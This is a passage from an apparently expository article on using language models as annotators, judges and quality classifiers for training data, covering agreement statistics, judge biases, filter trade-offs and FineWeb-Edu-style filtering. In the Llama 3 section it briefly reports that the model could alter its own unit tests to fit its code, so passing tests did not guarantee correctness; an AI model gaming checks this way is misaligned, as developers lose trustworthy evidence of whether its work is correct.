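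The mistakes also depended on which model wrote the text. Mismatches ranged from 6.2% for texts by GPT-3.5 to 28.9% for texts by OPT, an older model from Meta. A developer who saw only the average of 13.6% would not know that most of GPT-3.5's texts need no further checking but OPT's do.

A second check, on 900 of the new texts, found more than one kind of mismatch. GPT-5 mini again labeled more non-hateful texts as hateful (58) than hateful texts as non-hateful (19). But in another 34 cases, a person had classified the text as a refusal and GPT-5 mini had treated it as an ordinary answer. All the mismatches on GPT-4's texts were of this kind. Such mismatches are little evidence that the annotator fails to recognize hate speech, and a clearer definition of a refusal might prevent many of them. Becker and colleagues treated the existing human labels as correct, so a developer would first want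 to know whether a second human reviewer also considers the 58 texts non-hateful.

### Disagreements that leave the training data unchanged

Some label errors don't affect training, because the developer uses the labels only to decide which of two answers is better. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, created this kind of training data from 2,400 model answers to 100 legal questions. Each question came with six sets of source passages, half of which lacked the evidence needed to answer it.

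GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, labeled whether each answer attempted the question or declined for lack of evidence. For attempted answers, it also labeled whether the answer was supported by the passages, correct and complete. A fixed rule then compared pairs of answers to the same question with the same passages. If the passages contained the evidence, the rule preferred an attempted answer. If both answers were attempts, it compared their support, then correctness, then completeness, and stopped at the first difference. If the evidence was missing, the rule only checked which answer had declined. It dropped ties, leaving 1,220 pairs.

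Three other models then labeled the same answers. All four almost always agreed on whether an answer was an attempt, but on whether the passages supported it, Fleiss's kappa (which allows more than two annotators) was only 0.379. This understates their agreement, because 86% of the answers had the label "fully supported" and chance alone would have produced agreement 74.7% of the time. The models gave the same label 84.3% of the time, so kappa is (84.3 − 74.7) / (100 − 74.7), or 0.38.

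When Franzone and colleagues rebuilt the 1,220 pairs from the independent labels, 1,119 (91.7%) kept the same preferred answer, 15 reversed, and 86 no longer had a clear winner. A developer who judged the training data by the kappa of 0.379 would therefore have been much too pessimistic.

However, the 91.7% also somewhat overstates how reliable the pairs are. In 957 of them, the rule needed only the label on which the models almost always agreed, and 99.8% of these pairs kept their direction. Of the other 263, only about 164, or 62%, did. A model trained on this data would get a reliable signal about when to decline a question and a much noisier one about whether an answer is supported, correct or complete. All of these figures come from comparing models with models, not with people.

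### Testing annotators against people

Comparing an annotator directly with people removes the judge from the measurement. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) did this on a large scale, testing 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with human labels or ratings. Newer models have since replaced all 11.

GPT-4o's agreement with the human labels varied widely between tasks, with a kappa of 0.84 on one set of questions about which answer follows an instruction better and −0.24 on one about the safety of conversations. Where several people had labeled each item, the researchers also estimated how well a single person agreed with the group, which helps to distinguish a weak annotator from an ambiguous task. On the safety conversations, a single person reached only 0.27, so the task was hard for people too. On categorical judgments of Topical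 Chat, a set of conversations about everyday subjects, a single person reached 0.58 and GPT-4o only 0.05, so the low agreement there was mostly due to the model.

All 11 models agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts on graded ratings, and more closely with people's ratings of human writing than of model writing. If this still holds for current models, it is a problem for using them to annotate model outputs in specialist fields. Some of the lowest scores partly reflect refusals, because many models answered medical safety questions with explanations instead of a label, and the researchers replaced invalid responses with random labels.

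Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this kind of comparison into a yes-or-no decision on whether a model can replace human annotators. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and the model labels them too. The test then goes as follows:

1. Set one person aside and compare both that person's labels and the model's with those of the remaining people.
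2. Count the share of items on which the model agrees with the others at least as well as the person does, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model.
3. Subtract a margin from the person's share, because human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts.
4. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than what is left. If so, the model beats that person.
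5. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose the model does at least as well as one person on 85 of 100 items, and the person does at least as well as the model on 90. The person is better by 5 points, with a standard error of about 5. With the expert margin of 20 points, the model wins because the difference is three standard errors below the margin. With the crowdworker margin of 10 points, the difference is only one standard error below, so the model doesn't win. A model can therefore pass while being a little worse than the people it replaces. A model also scores higher on the test when it agrees with the majority, so it loses points for being right when most people are wrong.

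On nine of the ten datasets in the original experiments, at least one 2024 model passed with some style of prompt. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduced a version that doesn't require the same people to label every item. It repeatedly draws several human labels per item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much agreement changes. By default, the model passes if the test shows that disagreement grows by less than 10%. For example, if human agreement is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, it may fall to about 0.56.

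Eighteen models passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%) with a standard prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 (47%) with the best of several prompts for each combination. Passing depended mainly on the task. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that there is little shared judgment for a model to preserve.

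Choosing the best of many configurations can make models look more dependable than they are. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied the original test to models grading student responses in economics and medicine. At least one combination of model and prompt passed for 90 of the 103 grading criteria (87%). But only 42% of the 5,787 combinations passed, so a developer who picked one without testing it would probably have chosen one that failed.

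### When label errors change the conclusion

An annotator can be accurate and still mislead a researcher who uses its labels to compare groups. Suppose 40% of the texts about each of two groups are hateful. An annotator finds 92% of the hateful texts about both groups, but wrongly flags 18% of the harmless texts about the first group and 8% of those about the second. It is 86% accurate for the first group and 92% for the second, yet it labels 48% of the texts about the first group as hateful and 42% of those about the second. With 1,000 texts per group, this false difference is statistically significant, and labeling more texts would only make it look more certain. In the hate speech study, GPT-5 mini's F1 score for detecting hate ranged from 0.754 for texts about Asian people to 0.959 for texts about Christians, so unequal errors are realistic.

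In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often label errors lead to wrong conclusions. They had 18 models label data for 37 tasks from published social science studies, with several prompts, and produced 13 million labels. They used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos express more right-wing economic positions than another's, and compared the conclusions with those from human labels.

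The conclusions were wrong for about 31% of the hypotheses with the best models tested and for half with the smallest. Missed effects were more common than invented ones. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humor to over 65% for classifying ideology with some configurations, and it approached 70% for results close to the usual threshold of statistical significance. More accurate models did better, but accuracy explained much less of the variation in risk than the task did. Human agreement on the labels didn't predict the risk at all. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better, but the problem of unequal errors doesn't depend on a model's age.

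A researcher could also deliberately pick a model and prompt that produce the result they want. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one of the tested configurations produced a statistically significant effect. Baumann and colleagues call wrong conclusions from such choices "LLM hacking", whether intentional or not.

Using only 100 human labels kept false positives at around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when human and model labels were mixed without correction. Statistical corrections for the model's errors also reduced false positives, but raised the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Even with 1,000 human labels and no model labels, about 20% of the conclusions were wrong.

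## What a filter removes besides errors

Both an annotator's mistakes and a judge's rejections can be more common in some groups of texts than in others. Dropping rejected annotations lowers the error rate, but it may also leave the training data with fewer difficult inputs or fewer cautiously worded answers.

### Yield and residual error

A filter that drops rejects keeps the sound annotations that the judge accepts and the wrong ones that it misses. With e for the error rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-rejection rate:

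yield = (1 − e) × (1 − f) + e × (1 − d)

residual error rate = e × (1 − d) / yield

In the first section's batch of 1,000 annotations, of which 20% were wrong, the yield was 76% and the residual error rate was 5.3%. If the judge rejected 20% of the sound annotations instead of 10%, the yield would fall to 68% but the residual error rate would rise only to 5.9%, so false rejections mainly reduce the amount of data kept. If the judge still rejected 10% of the sound annotations but its detection rate fell from 80% to 60%, the yield would rise to 80% and the residual error rate to 10%. The filter would look more productive only because it kept more wrong annotations.

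When a judge gives scores, the cutoff determines both of its rates. The next table shows a hypothetical judge that scores the same kind of batch from 1 to 5.

| Lowest score kept | Detection rate | False-rejection rate | Yield | Residual error rate | Sound annotations lost per additional error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no filter) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20% | – |
| 2 | 20% | 1% | 95% | 16.8% | 0.2 |
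| 3 | 45% | 4% | 88% | 12.5% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 70% | 15% | 74% | 8.1% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 90% | 50% | 42% | 4.8% | 7 |

Each increase in the cutoff removes 40 or 50 errors, but the number of sound annotations lost grows from 8 to 280. Even the strictest cutoff leaves the 20 wrong annotations that the judge gave full marks.

Bhushan and colleagues' filter also required full marks. If it removed 71% of the ill-formed question-answer pairs in each of their two sets, about 7% of the remaining pairs in one set and about 13% in the other are ill-formed.

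### Easy and hard inputs

These formulas treat all inputs alike, but annotators make more mistakes on hard ones. Suppose a batch has 500 easy inputs and 500 hard ones, and the annotator gets 5% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones wrong. In both groups, the judge rejects 60% of the wrong annotations and 5% of the correct ones.

In a batch of 1,000 inputs, half easy and half hard, 25 easy inputs and 400 hard ones have wrong annotations, an error rate of 42.5%. The judge accepts the annotations for 461 easy inputs, 10 of them wrong, and for 255 hard inputs, 160 of them wrong. If the developer drops the rest, the error rate falls to 23.7%, and the share of hard inputs falls from half to 36%.

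The developer could instead regenerate each rejected annotation until the judge accepts one. If every attempt has the same chance of being wrong, 2.2% of the easy inputs and 62.7% of the hard ones end up with a wrong annotation. This keeps all the hard inputs, but 32.5% of all annotations are wrong. The table also includes a more expensive option, in which people correct every rejected annotation without error.

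| | Annotations kept | Wrong | Share of hard inputs | Correct annotations of hard inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 42.5% | 50% | 100 |
| Drop rejects | 716 | 23.7% | 36% | 95 |
| Regenerate until accepted | 1,000 | 32.5% | 50% | 186 |
| People correct the 284 rejects | 1,000 | 17.0% | 50% | 340 |

Dropping rejected annotations gives a lower error rate than regenerating them only because it changes the mix of inputs. If the developer dropped the rejects and then removed easy inputs until the two groups were equal in size again, 32.5% of the annotations would be wrong, the same as with regeneration. So about 10 points of the fall from 42.5% to 23.7% come from the judge distinguishing wrong annotations from sound ones, and the other 9 come from the data becoming easier.

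Dropping hard inputs can do little harm. Here it removes 245 of them, but only 5 had correct annotations. Correct hard examples were already scarce before filtering. Regeneration eases the shortage by leaving 186 instead of 95, but it also leaves 314 wrong ones instead of 160. Dropping does more damage if the judge also rejects more correct annotations when the input is hard. That is plausible, since GPT-4o graded barely better than chance on questions it could not answer itself. With a false-rejection rate of 30% on hard inputs, only 70 of the 100 correct annotations would survive.

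Regeneration also depends on the annotator sometimes getting a hard input right. Otherwise, more attempts only give the judge more chances to miss the error. If the annotator always fails on 80% of the hard inputs and 5% of the easy ones, and always succeeds on the rest, the final error rate is 42.5%, the same as without a filter. This assumes that the judge's verdicts on repeated attempts are independent. Real annotators are probably between these two extremes.

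It therefore helps to record how many attempts each annotation took. In the example with independent attempts, 24% of the annotations accepted on the first attempt are wrong, compared with 49% of those accepted on the second and 61% of those accepted later. A developer with a small budget for human review could spend it on the annotations that needed several attempts.

### Llama 3's code data

The best-known case of a filter that removed too many hard inputs comes from Meta's Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how the developers filtered answers to programming requests. They could not check the answers just by running the code, because the answers mixed code with explanations and some users had asked for pseudo-code or a change to a few lines. Earlier versions of Llama 3 therefore scored each answer 0 or 1 for correctness and 0 or 1 for style, and the developers kept only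 answers that scored 1 on both.

Benchmark results got worse, which the paper attributes primarily to the filter having "disproportionately removed examples with challenging prompts". The developers then revised some of the answers to the most challenging prompts until the judge accepted them, and they report that the resulting balance of quality and difficulty gave the best performance.

The account has no figures for how many answers the filter removed, how many of those were wrong, how far benchmark scores fell or how much the revisions helped. An answer could fail on style alone, so some of the removed answers may have been correct. The account is good evidence that losing hard inputs can outweigh the benefit of a strict filter, but other developers can't use it to decide where to set the cutoff.

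The remedy amounts to regenerating answers until the judge accepts them, so some of the revised answers probably contained errors that the judge missed. The judge was also an earlier version of the model being trained, so the two were likely to make the same errors. The benchmark results suggest that enough of the revisions were good to make the hard prompts worth keeping.

For about a million other programming dialogues, the developers could run the code. When a solution failed, the model received the error messages and test results and tried again. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but the model corrected them. This feedback is more informative than a bare rejection. However, the model could also change its own unit tests to fit the code, so passing them did not guarantee a correct solution. For difficult mathematics problems, the developers searched through many possible solution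 steps, guided by models that scored each step. Extra work of this kind on hard inputs makes it more likely that the judge will have a correct annotation to accept.

### How researchers test for surface features

A judge may also reject a correct annotation because of how it is written. To test for this, researchers change one surface feature of an answer, such as its length, while trying to keep its content the same. If the judge's verdict changes, the feature probably caused it.

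In *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), Ye, Wang and colleagues introduced CALM, an early collection of such tests that covers twelve biases, including self-preference. In most of the tests, a judge compares two answers before and after a change, such as a language model padding the worse answer with redundant sentences. Judges can also change their verdicts by chance, so the researchers sent the unchanged prompts a second time. On factual questions, GPT-4-Turbo repeated its verdict 99% of the time when the prompt was unchanged, but only 65% of the time after a model had rewritten an answer in an emotional tone.

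Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built JudgeBiasBench from pairs of answers with recorded human preferences. They started with 500 pairs for each of twelve biases. For features of style, Gemini 2.0 Flash added the feature to the worse answer and removed or weakened it in the better one. Gemini 2.5 Pro then compared the rewritten answers, and the researchers kept a pair only if the model's verdict matched the human preference. The benchmark measures how many of a judge's originally correct verdicts become wrong.

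The check by Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a judge filter, with the weakness that the Llama 3 developers ran into. It kept 291 of the 500 pairs for the length test. Some discarded rewrites may have changed which answer was better, but the added length may have misled Gemini about others. The benchmark may therefore lack some of the hardest tests and underestimate the bias of judges similar to Gemini.

These are the shares of correct verdicts that became wrong for five of the 18 judges, most of which date from 2025 or earlier:

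| Judge | Length | Cited authority | Formatting | Confident tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 3.1% | 22.1% | 5.9% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 5.6% | 13.7% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 41.2% | 12.9% | 22.4% | 17.7% |
| Prometheus 7B, a model trained as a judge | 51.2% | 62.5% | 53.2% | 68.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 3.1 8B, which scores one answer at a time | 15.5% | 3.6% | 20.4% | 6.3% |

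General-purpose models mostly did better than models trained specifically to write judgments. High accuracy on the original pairs did not guarantee robustness. Two scoring models were both right on about 83% of those pairs, but one changed twice as many correct verdicts as the other.

Not all of these changes show a preference for the feature. Across all twelve tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from correct to wrong and 291 from wrong to correct. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the numbers were 1,087 and 118, which is much stronger evidence of a consistent bias.

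### From rewarding padding to rejecting it

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (October 2026), Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff found that current judges react to some features in the opposite way from older ones. They repeated nine of CALM's tests with two judges from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. CALM had added padding only to the worse answer. They also added it to the better one, and did the same with invented citations. The table shows how often the judges preferred the better answer.

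| Feature and judge | Before the change | Feature on the worse answer | Feature on the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding: GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 72% | 95% |
| Padding: median 2026 judge | 97% | 98% | 85% |
| Invented citation: GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59% | 47% | 65% |
| Invented citation: median 2026 judge | 67% | 89% | 31% |
| Emotional tone: GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87% | 82% | 71% |
| Emotional tone: median 2026 judge | 97% | 99% | 30% |

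GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers and answers with citations, while the 2026 judges penalized both. A test that adds citations only to the worse answers would make the 2026 judges look more accurate, because penalizing the citation leads to the right verdict. Their bias against citations can cause wrong verdicts only when the better answer has the citation.

Whether these reactions are mistakes depends on what the judge is for. The citations were invented, and one credited Nelson Mandela with a remark about a bird leaving its nest, so distrusting them was reasonable. An emotional rewrite can also make an explanation less clear, and clarity was the main difference between the two answers in that test. But the rewriting model was instructed to keep the same conclusion, so a filter meant to remove only wrong answers should accept both versions. If it rejects the emotional version, it is also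 selecting for style.

The study mainly examined typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. They are attractive as filters because the median 2026 language-model judge costs 37 times as much. The researchers tested eight of them, and all eight were biased in at least three of twelve tests. Giving the better answer an emotional tone lowered the median model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

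Surface features changed the model's verdicts more often when it was less confident. In all but two of the tests, 30% of verdicts changed when the model had originally given its choice a probability below 0.6, compared with 3% when the probability was above 0.9. The exceptions were emotional tone and citations on the better answer, which changed even confident verdicts. Judges are probably less sure about hard inputs, so a filter may be more sensitive to style on the inputs it already tends to remove.

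A feature can affect which annotations a filter keeps without changing which answer the judge prefers. In the tests of tone, citations, answer order and claimed majority opinion, the median model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on about a fifth of the prompts without changing the verdict. If a developer keeps only annotations above a fixed probability, shifts of this size can change which ones are kept.

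### Judging one answer instead of two

Most of these tests compare two answers, but many filters judge one annotation at a time. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested how much this difference matters. They rewrote the answer a judge had ranked lower to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, without changing the facts. This reversed the ranking in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the two answers directly, and in about 9% when the judge scored each answer separately from 1 to 7. The four judges were Llama and Qwen models that are now outdated.

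Direct comparisons exaggerate small differences because the judge usually picks a winner. When two answers were equally good, the judges gave them the same score 85% to 93% of the time when scoring them separately, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons, although the prompt allowed ties. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini. Their average scores for two answers differed by 0.19 and 0.36 points respectively on a 10-point scale, yet they picked winners, and for many questions the winner changed when the researchers repeated the comparison.

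The 9% isn't necessarily the share of a filter's verdicts that would change, because a score can cross a cutoff without overtaking another answer's score, or vice versa.

Some biases cannot affect a judge that reads one annotation at a time:

- Position bias requires two answers in some order. It has also become much weaker. In the October 2026 study, swapping the answers changed 37 of 100 verdicts by GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 by GPT-4o, beyond what chance would produce, but at most 6 by any of the five newer language models. The typed decision models still changed 8 to 24.
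- JudgeBiasBench also tests the effect of placing "wait, wait, wait… let me think about it" between two answers, which makes the later one look like a correction.

Length, formatting, tone, hedging and citations are part of the annotation, so they can affect a yes/no verdict. It is less clear whether a claimed majority opinion would, because existing tests cover only claims that most people prefer one of two answers. A pipeline could also tell a judge that most annotators agreed with a single label, and the tests don't measure how the judge would react to that.

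Developers who repair annotations must decide whether to show the judge the earlier version. Ye and colleagues had judges score revised answers with and without the revision history. Seeing the history changed average scores by 0.3 points or less, raising them for some judges and lowering them for others. Developers can avoid this small effect by showing the judge only the final version.

### Hedged answers

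*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) comes closest to testing a real filter, because its judges gave yes/no verdicts on single answers. People had already marked the 2,000 answers to factual questions as correct or incorrect. GPT-4o added phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "very confidently" to the answers, and people checked the results. The judges also received a correct reference answer, so they did not need to guess from its tone whether an answer was correct.

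These are the results for answers by GPT-4:

| Judge | Correct answers rejected: plain | Correct answers rejected: hedged | Wrong answers rejected: plain | Wrong answers rejected: hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.3% | 26.3% | 82.1% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.2% | 8.2% | 67.9% | 76.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.0% | 52.2% | 46.8% | 87.2% |

Hedging raised both the detection rate and the false-rejection rate, as a stricter cutoff would. GPT-4-Turbo was an exception and rejected slightly fewer correct answers when they were hedged. Human judges were correct about 87% of the time with or without hedging, although each group judged only 100 answers.

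Adding confident phrases did not make GPT-4o more lenient, as it rejected 8.8% of the correct answers that contained them. The confident-tone results in JudgeBiasBench may therefore partly reflect a penalty for hedging, because that test made the worse answer more assertive and the better one less assertive.

A filter with this bias changes the style of the training data even if it removes many errors. Suppose half of the correct answers are hedged before filtering. Hedged answers would make up 44% of the correct answers that remain after filtering with GPT-4o, and only 33% after filtering with Llama 3 8B. If the annotator hedges mostly on difficult questions, the filter also removes correct answers to those questions. Both judges are from 2024, so these figures may not apply to current models, but the 2026 judges reacted strongly to tone, so they should be checked for the same effect.

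A developer can run the same test on a new filter with a few hundred annotations that people have checked, each in a plain version and in versions with hedging, padding or different formatting. Sending the plain version to the judge twice shows how often the verdict changes by chance. The sample needs enough correct annotations, because a judge that rejects wrong annotations for their hedging appears to be better at detecting errors.

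## Quality classifiers trained on a model's scores

Developers train language models on trillions of words of web text, which would cost too much to score with a large judge model. Instead, they have the judge score a small sample of documents and train a much smaller model, the quality classifier, to predict those scores. The classifier then scores the whole corpus, and the developers discard every document below a cutoff. People wrote most of these documents, so the judge's scores are themselves the annotations rather than a check on another model's work. The classifier learns whatever mistakes those scores contain.

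### FineWeb-Edu

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes FineWeb-Edu, the best-known dataset of this kind. Its pages come from FineWeb, a collection of English web pages containing 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Llama 3 70B scored 460,000 random FineWeb pages for educational value from 0 to 5.

The prompt builds up the score one point at a time. A page gets the first point for some basic information on an educational topic, the third for coherent text that introduces concepts from school curricula, and the fifth for being perfectly suited to teaching children. The prompt focuses on school-level material to keep the judge from favoring highly technical pages, such as research paper abstracts.

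The classifier uses an embedding model with 110 million parameters to turn each page into a list of numbers, then a linear regression to predict Llama 3's score from those numbers. Penedo and colleagues fitted the regression on 410,000 of the scored pages and tested it on the other 50,000. Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s. Llama 3 70B has over 600 times as many parameters as the embedding model, so scoring every page with it would probably have taken millions of GPU-hours.

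The researchers rounded the predicted scores to whole numbers and kept pages that scored at least 3, so a prediction of 2.5 was enough. This left 1.3 trillion tokens, or 9%. A cutoff of 2 leaves 5.4 trillion, or 36%, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). The rejection rate is 91% with a cutoff of 3 and 64% with a cutoff of 2. Neither number estimates an error rate, because an accurate hotel review can have little educational value.

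At the cutoff of 3, the classifier had an F1 score of 82% on the test pages. If precision and recall were equal, about 18% of the pages it kept had a lower score from Llama 3, and it dropped about 18% of the pages that Llama 3 would have kept. Llama 3's scores were the reference standard, so the F1 score does not measure how often people would agree with either model.

Developers still use this method. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to score 500,000 German documents for coherence, information value and educational quality. It then trained a separate classifier for each criterion, again with a cutoff of 3 for educational quality.

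### Classifiers that compare two sets of text

Other quality classifiers learn from example texts instead of a model's scores. Developers choose a set of texts they consider good, such as Wikipedia, and train the classifier to tell them from ordinary web pages. A page's score is the estimated probability that it belongs to the chosen set, and the developers keep the pages with the highest scores. Filters of this kind helped select the training data for GPT-3 and the first LLaMA models.

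For FineWeb-Edu, the prompt defines quality. In the two-set method, the definition depends on the chosen texts and also on the web pages the classifier compares them with. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, examined what this comparison does. An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of texts from both sets gives a document this score:

score = h / (h + w)

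Here h is how common such documents are in the chosen set, and w is how common they are in the web corpus. The ranking therefore depends only on h / w. The next table shows an invented example.

| Kind of text | Share of chosen set | Share of web corpus | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step explanations | 10% | 1% | 10 | 0.91 |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 60% | 20% | 3 | 0.75 |
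| Casual discussion | 30% | 79% | 0.38 | 0.28 |

Articles are the most typical texts in the chosen set, but explanations score higher because they are rarer on the web. If a developer keeps the highest-scoring 1% of the corpus, the filtered data consist entirely of explanations, which make up only a tenth of the chosen set. A high-scoring document is therefore unlike ordinary web text, but it may not be typical of the chosen set.

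Nait Saada and colleagues tested this by training small models on selections from RedPajama-V2, a large web corpus. They used several chosen sets and increasingly strict filters. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a benchmark of school science questions, generally rose with stricter filtering. But for most chosen sets, the models' predictions of the chosen texts improved only up to a point, then got worse. For two of the sets, models trained with some strict filters predicted the chosen texts worse than a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

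To find out why, the researchers divided one chosen set, KnowledgePile, into tenths by classifier score. As filtering became stricter, the models predicted the top tenth steadily better and the bottom tenth much worse. The top tenth was also the most similar to the ARC-Easy questions. The filter therefore in effect drops the part of KnowledgePile that resembles ordinary web pages, which was of little use for the benchmark.

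This can make filtered data better for training than the chosen set. In one experiment, the researchers used OpenOrca, a set of instructions and answers, to select the top 20% of the web corpus. They then trained a second classifier with that 20% as the new chosen set, and used it to keep the top 1% of the corpus. A model trained on the 1% reached an accuracy of 53.8%, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the 20%. However, the "high-quality" set here was itself a fifth of a web crawl, so the result is better evidence about strict and lenient filtering than about whether filtered web pages can be better training data than carefully edited books.

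Nait Saada and colleagues also tried a more demanding test of quality. If one dataset is cleaner than another, a model trained on the cleaner one may predict even the dirtier text better than a model trained on the dirtier text, because clean data are easier to learn from. They mostly found this effect when they made documents worse by shuffling their tokens, but not when they ranked documents by classifier score, which suggests that the score mainly captures style and subject.

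The formula does not apply directly to FineWeb-Edu, because its classifier predicts a score from 0 to 5 instead of comparing two sets. But the classifier's scores could also depend on style.

### The same page in Wikipedia style

*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tested this by having Qwen 2.5 72B rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. Three classifiers trained on language models' scores then rated both versions.

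| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Documents that rose to the cutoff of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |

The body of the paper gives 6% for FineWeb-Edu, and the abstract gives about 7%. Either figure is large for a filter that keeps only 9% of FineWeb's tokens. If documents pass about as often as tokens, rewriting every page would add two documents for every three the filter already accepts.

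Some of the higher scores may be deserved. The FineWeb-Edu prompt gives fewer points to disorganized writing, so a clearer version of the same page should score higher. The classifiers also process at most 512 tokens, so removing a long menu from the top of a page could fit more of the article within that limit. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also acknowledge that the rewriting model may not have preserved the content perfectly. Still, a site owner can improve a page's chances of getting into the training data by changing its style, and the researchers warn that malicious actors could do this.

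The finding also matters for developers who rewrite documents to improve them. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German language model, reports doing this for pages that scored between 1.5 and 2. Style alone can raise the score, so a higher score after rewriting is weak evidence that the page has become more useful.

But FineWeb-Edu's filter selects for more than style. Penedo and colleagues trained one model on FineWeb and another on FineWeb-Edu, then compared how well they predicted many kinds of text, measured by perplexity (lower is better).

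| Text | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia: mathematics and logic | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Wikipedia: sports and recreation | 11.3 | 14.7 |
| Wikipedia: arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 |
| Research papers | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Tweets in African American-aligned English | 246.9 | 575.1 |
| Tweets in white-aligned English | 98.5 | 192.4 |

Filtering improved predictions of Wikipedia articles on mathematics and worsened predictions of those on sports and entertainment. Wikipedia articles share a style whatever their subject, so the subject of a page must matter as well as its style. Research papers also became easier to predict, even though the prompt was meant to keep the judge from favoring technical material.

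Other comparisons show the same preferences. FineWeb-Edu contains relatively more text about education and history than FineWeb, and less about business, entertainment and travel. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz scored 20,000 pages from each of 26 domains, and science was among the highest-scoring. Rewriting raised the average score in every domain.

They also checked the judge behind the classifier. Three students scored each of 100 documents using the FineWeb-Edu prompt, and their scores were on average 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary pages. The researchers had picked documents whose classifier scores changed most after rewriting, so the sample contained many cases where style affected the score. They had also balanced the sample across the judge's scores. Most web pages score low, so this overrepresented high scores, some of which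 were probably high by chance.

### Scores in 35 languages

If a judge scored every page 0.77 points too high, a developer could raise the cutoff to compensate. Ranking pages in the wrong order is a bigger problem, so Ali, Brack and colleagues compared rankings when they built JQL, a filter for 35 European languages (*Judging Quality Across Languages*, 2025).

Three people scored each of 511 English pages with the FineWeb-Edu prompt. The researchers trained them first, because some people in a pilot had misunderstood the written instructions. Machine translation then produced versions of the pages in the other languages. The researchers compared the models' rankings with the human ones using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. These are the averages over the 35 languages for the three judges they selected:

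| Judge | Judge's own scores | Classifier trained on its scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The small classifiers ranked pages slightly better than the judges whose scores they were trained on. Ali and colleagues attribute this partly to the classifiers' fractional scores, which can separate pages that a judge gives the same whole number, and partly to the quality of the embedding model. A classifier can still learn a judge's biases even if it ranks pages better.

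The three classifiers ranked documents similarly, with correlations above 0.87, but the one trained on Gemma's scores gave higher scores than the other two. A cutoff of 3 would therefore keep different amounts of text depending on the judge. Ali and colleagues used ranks instead, keeping a document only if all three classifiers placed it in the top 40%, or the top 30% in a stricter version. This fixes each classifier's rejection rate in advance, so the rate doesn't measure the quality of the corpus.

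The researchers compared JQL with the hand-written rules that produced FineWeb2, a multilingual dataset. They trained models with 2 billion parameters in 13 languages and measured the probability the models gave to correct benchmark answers. The top-40% version raised this probability by 4.6% by the end of training, even though it kept 4.8% more tokens than the rules. The top-30% version raised it by 7.2% and kept 15.8% fewer tokens.

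All the human-scored pages were translations from English, so good results on them show that a classifier can read Estonian, but not that it recognizes a good text about Estonian history by an Estonian author. Even on translations, the classifiers did noticeably worse in Irish, Maltese and Basque. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) chose its judge using 50 texts originally written in Romanian and 50 translated ones. This is a better test in principle, although 50 original texts is a small sample.

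### Whose writing the filters remove

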